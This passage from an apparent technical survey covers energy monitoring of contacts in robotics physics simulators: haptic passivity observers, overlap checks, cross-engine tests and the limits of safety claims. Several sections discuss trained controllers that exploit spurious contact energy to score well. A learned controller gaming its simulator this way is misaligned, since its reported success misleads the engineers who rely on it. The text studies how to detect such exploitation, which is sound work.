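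In *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems* (2002), Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues tried the method on a virtual object with a stiffness of 90,000 N/m, which a person approached at about 0.2 m/s. The contact was unstable without the controller. With it, the handle settled after about 13 bounces, but the controller did not act until after the eighth. The early bounces had absorbed energy, and later bounces had to generate more than that amount before the energy sum became negative.

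To avoid the delay, they reset the sum to zero whenever the force stayed below 0.2 N for 0.01 s, which indicated that the handle had left the object. The controller then started about 0.2 s sooner, and the handle settled after about 8 bounces. With a much shorter waiting time, the sum was reset too often, and with a high force threshold and a long waiting time, it was never reset during contact.

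The patent also reports a test with a long time step, in which a wall with a stiffness of 30,000 N/m updated its force only every 15 ms. The contact was highly unstable without the controller, with force pulses up to 200 N. The controller reduced these to a single pulse that faded over about a second.

The patent shows that, for any network of connected parts, measurements at its outer connections are enough to calculate the energy of the whole. This total is convenient in haptics, where the aim is to protect the person holding the handle, but in a simulation a loss at one foot could cancel out a gain at the other. A simulator records every contact, so a simulation monitor can give each one its own observer and reset it when the bodies separate.

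The monitor should also use the average velocity over the step. In the test case, where Baumgarte stabilization pushes a resting 1 kg body out of the floor at 1 m/s, the velocity at the start of the step is zero, so an observer that used it would record no energy even though the body gains 0.5 J. In haptics, *Sampled- and continuous-time passivity and stability of virtual environments* presents a similar refinement, an observer that no longer assumes constant velocity within a sample.

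The damping formula is also inexact for a simulated body. It gives α = 50 N·s/m to remove the 0.5 J at h = 0.01 s, but the resulting force slows the body to 0.5 m/s within one step, which removes only 0.375 J. The observer records 0.5 J as removed and turns the damping off, so a quarter of the energy remains. The damping force would also pull the body towards the floor, which a contact can't do. For judging a finished controller, recording the breach without changing the motion is better. For preventing the gain during training, an energy clamp in the solver is more direct.

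### Overlap depth is a different test

An overlap check and an energy account catch different errors. The table shows the results of both for cases from earlier sections. The overlap limit is 1 mm, measured on the bodies' real shapes.

| Case | Overlap check | Energy account |
|---|---|---|
| Robot climbs by pushing its feet 1 mm into the floor | Passes | Breach of 9.8 W |
| False contact throws a can out of a basket | Passes | Breach of 2.4 J |
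| Motor slowly presses a foot 2 cm into a soft contact, then releases it | Fails | No breach |
| Gripper holds a cylinder partly inside a container wall | Fails | No breach if the motors supply the force |
| Agent pushes itself along on a box it is holding | Passes | No breach |

In IndustReal, Tang and colleagues used a single maximum overlap depth per episode, which can't show how often a shallow overlap recurred. But only the overlap check can reject an episode in which a robot forces a peg through the wall of a socket, since the motors may have done all the work and the energy account would then still balance.

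### Running the controller under another contact model

A breach shows that the controller gained spurious energy, but not that its score depended on that energy. To test for dependence, researchers can run the same controller from the same starting states with a solver that adds less energy, for example one with split impulses or a low speed cap. If the score collapses and the energy account shows that the energy missing from the second run had come from contacts, the controller probably relied on it.

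Some engines make it easy to turn off the correction that pushes overlapping bodies apart. In a benchmark of several simulators, the Robotic Systems Lab at ETH Zurich, which develops its own simulator, set the error reduction parameter to zero in Bullet and ODE because the correction doesn't preserve energy or momentum. Without the correction, bodies that overlap stay that way, so the setting suits short tests better than long ones.

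A drop in success after switching simulators doesn't prove that a policy exploited contacts, because the switch can change more than contact handling. *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained a policy in a model where the arm followed every command perfectly, then ran it unchanged in MuJoCo. The policy's success rate fell by 20 to 25 percentage points at every controller setting tried, because a real motor controller lags behind its commands.

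Agreement between two simulators can also mislead, because simulators with different names may share a physics engine. *ComFree-Sim* points out that MJX and MJWarp are both built on MuJoCo, while Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim use PhysX. Conversely, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, an experiment reported as Isaac Lab may use either PhysX or MuJoCo Warp, which make different contact errors. A useful report therefore names the engine, solver, version and time step.

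Two independent solvers can give similar results that are both wrong. In the test case at h = 0.01 s, the body should gain no energy, but it gains 0.5 J with Baumgarte stabilization at β = 0.2 and 0.78 J with MuJoCo's default time constant. A comparison with a simulator that prevents overlap would be more informative, provided the starting state has no overlap.

A robust controller may also score well in every engine. Erez, Tassa and Todorov, in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, mention a walking controller that performed about equally well in four engines in an earlier study. This is good evidence that the controller doesn't need the peculiarities of any one engine, but weak evidence that the engines' contacts are correct.

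Erez and colleagues, who developed MuJoCo, ran the same models in five engines and recorded energy and contact penetration, among other quantities. Since most robots don't conserve energy, their main measure of accuracy compared each engine's motion with its own motion at a time step of 1/64 ms. This works for integration errors that vanish as the time step shrinks. But if a body starts 5 cm inside the floor, Baumgarte stabilization with β = 0.2 would throw it out at 640 m/s at that time step, making the reference motion far worse than the one under test.

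### Related checks from 2025 and 2026

No published work from these two years appears to keep an energy account for each contact a trained controller makes. The closest test is in *PhysCodeBench* (2026), which checks whether momentum and energy behave as they should, within a 5% tolerance, in simulations written by AI systems. The best system passed 76.2% of the energy checks for elastic scenes and 80.7% for inelastic ones. These checks are meant to find mistakes in the simulated scene, not controllers that exploit the engine. If a monitor allowed a 5% energy gain at every contact, a controller could double its energy in 15 contacts.

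Other projects use energy or the equations of motion during training. *PH-Dreamer* (2026) trains a model to predict a system's energy, with MuJoCo's energy values as ground truth, and uses the model to encourage efficient movement. *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (2026) penalizes a policy when its motion departs from equations built from the robot's masses and geometry. Neither method checks whether a contact returned more energy than it absorbed.

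*Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) studied physics failures in software that uses physics engines. Of these failures, 40% were violations of gravity, 28.2% were violations of Newton's laws, and 13.2% were collision-detection failures. The categories describe visible errors in motion, so a body thrown upwards by an overlap correction could belong to any of the three.

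### What this means for safety claims

A proof that a controller is safe in a simulator holds only for that simulator's physics, including its contact errors. The same is true of test results, however many trials they include. For example, a legged robot might pass a stumble-recovery test because the simulated floor returned 5 J that a real floor would have absorbed.

The energy inequality is a condition on the model, so engineers can check it separately from the controller. For example, suppose a 10 kg robot must not raise its centre of mass by more than 1 m, and its motors can do at most 60 J of work before it takes off. If contacts never add energy, the robot can rise at most 0.61 m, whatever its controller does. But if the energy account tolerates a gain of up to 0.5 J per contact, 100 contacts could add 50 J and the robot could rise 1.12 m, so the safety claim depends on that tolerance.

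Engineers can establish the condition by proof or by testing. The virtual-wall condition from haptics covers every way a person could move the handle. *A novel theory for sampled data system passivity* presents a way to connect a continuous system to a sampled one so that the connection stays passive at any sampling period. Such a proof is much harder for a full robotics engine, which has many contacts and stops its solver before it converges at each step. A log from a test is easier to produce but covers only the motions in that test.

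Automated searches can make those tests more demanding. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, varied the starting states of simulations in four engines and found 5,932 inputs that led to wrong results in about 20 days of testing. Their test for the simulated motion required different starting states to lead to different final states, and they excluded friction. A correctly simulated inelastic landing breaks that rule, since balls dropped from different heights can all end up at rest in the same place. They didn't check energy. An energy inequality allows such landings and also works with friction.

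Researchers could use the contact accounts to search for energy errors by training a controller whose only reward is the energy that contacts return beyond what they absorbed. If a long search within the robot's real motor limits finds only tiny gains, a controller trained for another task is less likely to have found a large one. Finding a large gain would show which contact to fix before anyone relies on the simulator's results.
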